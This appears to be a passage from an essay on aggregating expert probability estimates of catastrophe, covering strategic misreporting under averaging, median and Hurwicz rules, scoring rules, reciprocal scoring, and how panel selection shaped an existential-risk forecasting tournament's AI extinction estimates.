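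Averaging doesn't remove the temptation to report extreme numbers. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, study voters who choose a number between 0 and 1 by averaging their votes. In equilibrium, voters who want a higher result vote 1 and those who want a lower one vote 0. Three equally weighted experts with preferred numbers of 2%, 10% and 30% would report 0%, 0% and 90%, making the average 30%, the third expert's preferred number.

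The result is still a median, but the extra ballots are at the voters' cumulative weights, here one third and two thirds, instead of all at h. A lone extremist therefore has much less power. The next table uses a panel of 99 experts who prefer 5% and one who prefers 99%.

| What the official acts on | Honest reports | Strategic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Highest report | 99% | 99% |
| Hurwicz rule with h = 0.5 | 52% | 50% |
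| Average | 5.9% | 5% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |

Under averaging, the 99 experts lower their reports just enough to cancel out the hundredth expert's report. Renault and Trannoy assume that the voters know one another's favourites, which is a lot to assume of a survey but reasonable for a committee that has argued for years. Yamamura's *On Coalitional Stability and Single-peakedness* (2011) reports that voters can also learn to play the equilibrium of some rules of this kind, and it extends the median result for coalitions to a much wider class of voting mechanisms. A cleverer way of combining the reports might therefore only change where the extra ballots lie.

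The median limits the damage because one exaggerator can shift it no further than a neighbouring report. But as earlier sections described, it also limits the influence of an outlier who is honest and right. An official who wants some caution without leaving the decision to one person could act on a higher percentile, such as the tenth-highest report out of a hundred. That is also one of Moulin's rules, and several experts would have to exaggerate to move it far.

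*Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) extends Moulin's approach to ordered outcomes, such as the strength of an eruption. A rule is level-strategyproof if, for every threshold on the scale, no expert can bring the group's probability of staying below the threshold closer to her own by misreporting. Rules that take the highest, lowest or median report at each threshold are level-strategyproof, but weighted averages are not unless one expert has all the weight.

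The most cautious of these rules uses the most worried expert at each threshold. In the opening example, it takes C's probability of 0.40 for an outcome at least as bad as collapse and B's probability of 0.10 for extinction. The resulting probabilities are 0.10 for extinction, 0.30 for collapse without extinction, and 0.60 for neither. This probability function lies outside the hull and violates a judgment that all three experts share. An official who insists on honest reports at every threshold may therefore have to give up the hull's main advantage.

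Laraki and Varloot's results have the same limit as Moulin's. An expert honestly reports the distribution she wants the official to adopt, which may not be the one she believes. They note that if the official allows for any preferences, only dictatorships are strategy-proof, by a theorem of Gibbard and Satterthwaite.

### Experts who want people to notice them

When an official publishes a range of expert probabilities, it shows only the lowest and highest estimates. An expert who wants attention therefore has a reason to report an extreme number, and a rival who also wants attention has a reason to report a more extreme one. Wanting a reputation for good judgment can instead lead experts to avoid extremes, because a number far from everyone else's may look like a mistake.

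Economists have modelled both pressures on professional forecasters. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, find that forecasters who want clients to think they are well informed shade their forecasts towards what everyone already expected, but only when clients assume the forecasts are honest. When clients allow for the forecasters' motives, the forecasts become imprecise but are not shaded. They also find that a contest with a single winner drives forecasts apart. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, find that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival may report more extreme probabilities than she believes, even under a payment scheme that would otherwise make honest reporting her best choice.

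A contest can make the bounds vacuous even when the forecasters agree. Suppose 100 forecasters all give an event a 5% probability, and the one closest to the truth wins a prize, with ties split. In equilibrium, 95 of them report 0% and five report 100%. The 95 share the prize if the event doesn't happen, and the five share it if it does. Each forecaster expects 1% of the prize whether they report 0% or 100%, because 0.95/95 = 0.05/5, and a report in between never wins. The hull of these reports runs from 0% to 100%, but their plain average is exactly 5%.

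### Paying for accuracy

The usual remedy for strategic reports is a proper scoring rule, which pays an expert according to the outcome so that she expects to earn the most by being honest. One such rule pays 1 − (r − x)² for a report r, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert with credence p maximizes her expected payment by reporting r = p.

This fails for extinction, because nobody can collect the payment afterwards. Only the branch in which humanity survives counts, and the expected payment becomes

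(1 − p)(1 − r²).

This is highest at r = 0 for every credence below 1. A scoring rule for extinction therefore rewards every expert for reporting that it won't happen.

The official could instead pay in advance and ask for the money back, with interest, if humanity survives. Such a loan is attractive to someone who expects extinction, but it is a poor way to measure small probabilities over long periods. Over 74 years, roughly the time left until 2100, a 5% chance of never having to repay lowers the expected repayment by about 5%, while raising the interest rate from 3% to 3.1% increases it by 7.5%. A difference of a tenth of a point in the interest rate the expert considers fair therefore affects the loan's appeal more than the entire 5% risk does.

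Experts can be paid after a catastrophe that leaves survivors, but the wait weakens the incentive to report honestly. Suppose an expert with a credence of 5% will earn up to $1,000 in 2100 under the quadratic rule above. If she reports 0%, she loses an expected $2.50, which is worth about 28 cents today at an interest rate of 3%. Almost any interest in policy or publicity would outweigh that. Laraki and Varloot restrict their analysis to rules without payments because the events they consider may be far off or have catastrophic consequences.

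### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters with good track records into two teams that can't communicate, and paying each forecaster more the closer she comes to predicting the other team's median forecast. The organiser can check these predictions immediately. If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, her best guess about its median is also her best guess about the truth.

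They tested the method on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those under a proper scoring rule, and both groups beat a control group with no incentive for accuracy. They also had highly accurate forecasters estimate how many lives 13 government policies would save in the COVID-19 pandemic. A proper scoring rule could not be applied to those estimates, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy.

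The incentive depends on what each forecaster expects of the others. In an example by Karger and colleagues, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. It is an equilibrium for all three to give a careless 0, a quick 100 million or a carefully researched 500 million. The careful answer is the only equilibrium if the forecasters know that at least one of them always works hard and expect everyone who works hard to reach the same answer.

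That second condition is doubtful for extinction, since the forecasters in the 2022 tournament still disagreed widely after months of discussion. An expert who believes 30% but expects the other team to settle on 0.4% maximises her payment by writing 0.4%. Reciprocal scoring can therefore lead experts to conform instead of exaggerating. If they all aim at the same median, the hull of their forecasts will be narrow, and an official may mistake that for agreement about the danger.

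Forecasters can also earn more by ignoring unusual knowledge. Karger and colleagues consider a forecaster who has read a useful article that few others know. If each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so she should use it. But if each has only a one-in-a-thousand chance, there is a 95% chance that they all miss it, and she earns more by ignoring it. This can discourage an expert from reporting a danger that only she has thought of, which is the sort of thing a cautious official most wants to hear about.

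The tournament used a different version. Hadshar, who wrote about its AI results with the institute that ran it, explains that participants gave their own forecasts for years after 2030 and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. Their reciprocal score depended on these predictions. An expert was therefore free to report an unpopular credence, but her own forecast earned no direct reward for accuracy. It still affected the medians that others were trying to predict, though only slightly in a group of 88.

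In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend reciprocal scoring for questions about existential risk because forecasters get feedback within days instead of decades. They treat the scores as an imperfect substitute for checks against real outcomes and acknowledge that organisers must set ground rules that prevent collusion and lazy guessing. Hadshar reports some evidence that people with high scores forecast the near future more accurately, but says it is unclear whether they also do so for the distant future.

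### Have experts shaded their estimates?

The surveys and the tournament recorded what people reported but did not separately measure what they believed, so their results cannot show whether any respondent deliberately overstated or understated the probability of catastrophe. The patterns that strategic reporting would produce also have other explanations. For example, answers of exactly 0% and 100% could be exaggerations, but they could also come from rounding, misunderstanding or real conviction.

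In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant listed several reasons why the two groups in the tournament had failed to converge. Among the stronger ones was his allegation that biases had led experts to rate the risks too high and superforecasters to rate them too low. He also wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. He gave no evidence, and such biases need not be deliberate.

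Mixed motives are better documented in other fields. Laraki and Varloot cite controversies over conflicts of interest on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, whose recommendations the agency follows about 70% of the time. A conflict of interest gives an expert a motive to misreport but doesn't prove that she did. Similar motives are easy to imagine for catastrophic risk. A researcher who works on preventing a danger may get more funding if others fear it, and an employee of a company whose product poses the danger may prefer that others not fear it.

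The published answers also come from surveys that mostly reported medians, which one respondent among hundreds could hardly have moved by exaggerating. If an official announced that she would act on the ends of the range, respondents would have a new reason to exaggerate. Honest answers in the past are therefore weak evidence that experts would answer her honestly.

Researchers could test directly whether experts shade their answers. They could randomly assign experts to two groups, tell one that officials will act on the highest answer and the other that officials will act on the median, and compare the two sets of answers. Comparing signed answers with anonymous ones would show how much concern for reputation affects what experts report.

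### Choosing the panel

The results about honest reporting don't protect the official from the organiser who chooses the experts. In the previous section's panel, one expert reports 0.001%, one reports 50% and 98 report 5%, and the measure breaks even at 10%. Even if everyone reports honestly, an official who acts on the highest report will fund the measure if the organiser invites the expert at 50% and refuse if he leaves her out. To push the median above 10%, the organiser would have to leave out nearly everyone except her.

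The hull does resist attempts to stack the panel. Inviting ten like-minded colleagues instead of one can shift an average or a median a long way, but the extra nine don't change the range. An organiser who wants a wide range needs only one extreme expert at each end, whereas one who wants a narrow range must keep out every outlier. An open invitation therefore helps those who want wide bounds.

An organiser can influence the result unintentionally. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about human extinction is common. Involvement in the movement could have raised the experts' estimates, or concern about the risks could have led people to both the movement and the tournament. The organisers seem to have had trouble finding experts willing to spend so much time on the tournament, so the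 imbalance isn't evidence of manipulation.

Selecting people by skill can also skew a panel. The table gives the tournament's median probability of extinction from AI by 2100, for everyone and for the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score.

| Group | Everyone | Top fifth by reciprocal score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% (88 people) | 0.088% (16 people) |
| AI experts | 3% (29 people) | 0.24% (5 people) |

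An official who kept only the top scorers would cut the superforecasters' median to about a quarter and the experts' to about a twelfth. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. On a different measure of skill, the better forecasters might be those who give higher risks. A commenter on the announcement named two forecasting groups and one individual who had done well in another forecasting contest, and all three gave higher risks from AI than the average superforecaster did. He admitted that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed the pattern because he shared their views.

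Letting the two sides of a dispute nominate the experts can bring back the exaggeration that honest reporting was meant to prevent, even though it seems fairer. If the official uses the Hurwicz rule, each side does best by nominating the most extreme expert it can find, and the range will be close to vacuous even if both nominees sincerely believe their numbers. Drawing names at random from a list fixed before anyone's estimate is known stops the organiser and both sides from choosing the experts. The official still decides how many names to draw, and with the hull that decision alone can widen or narrow the bounds.
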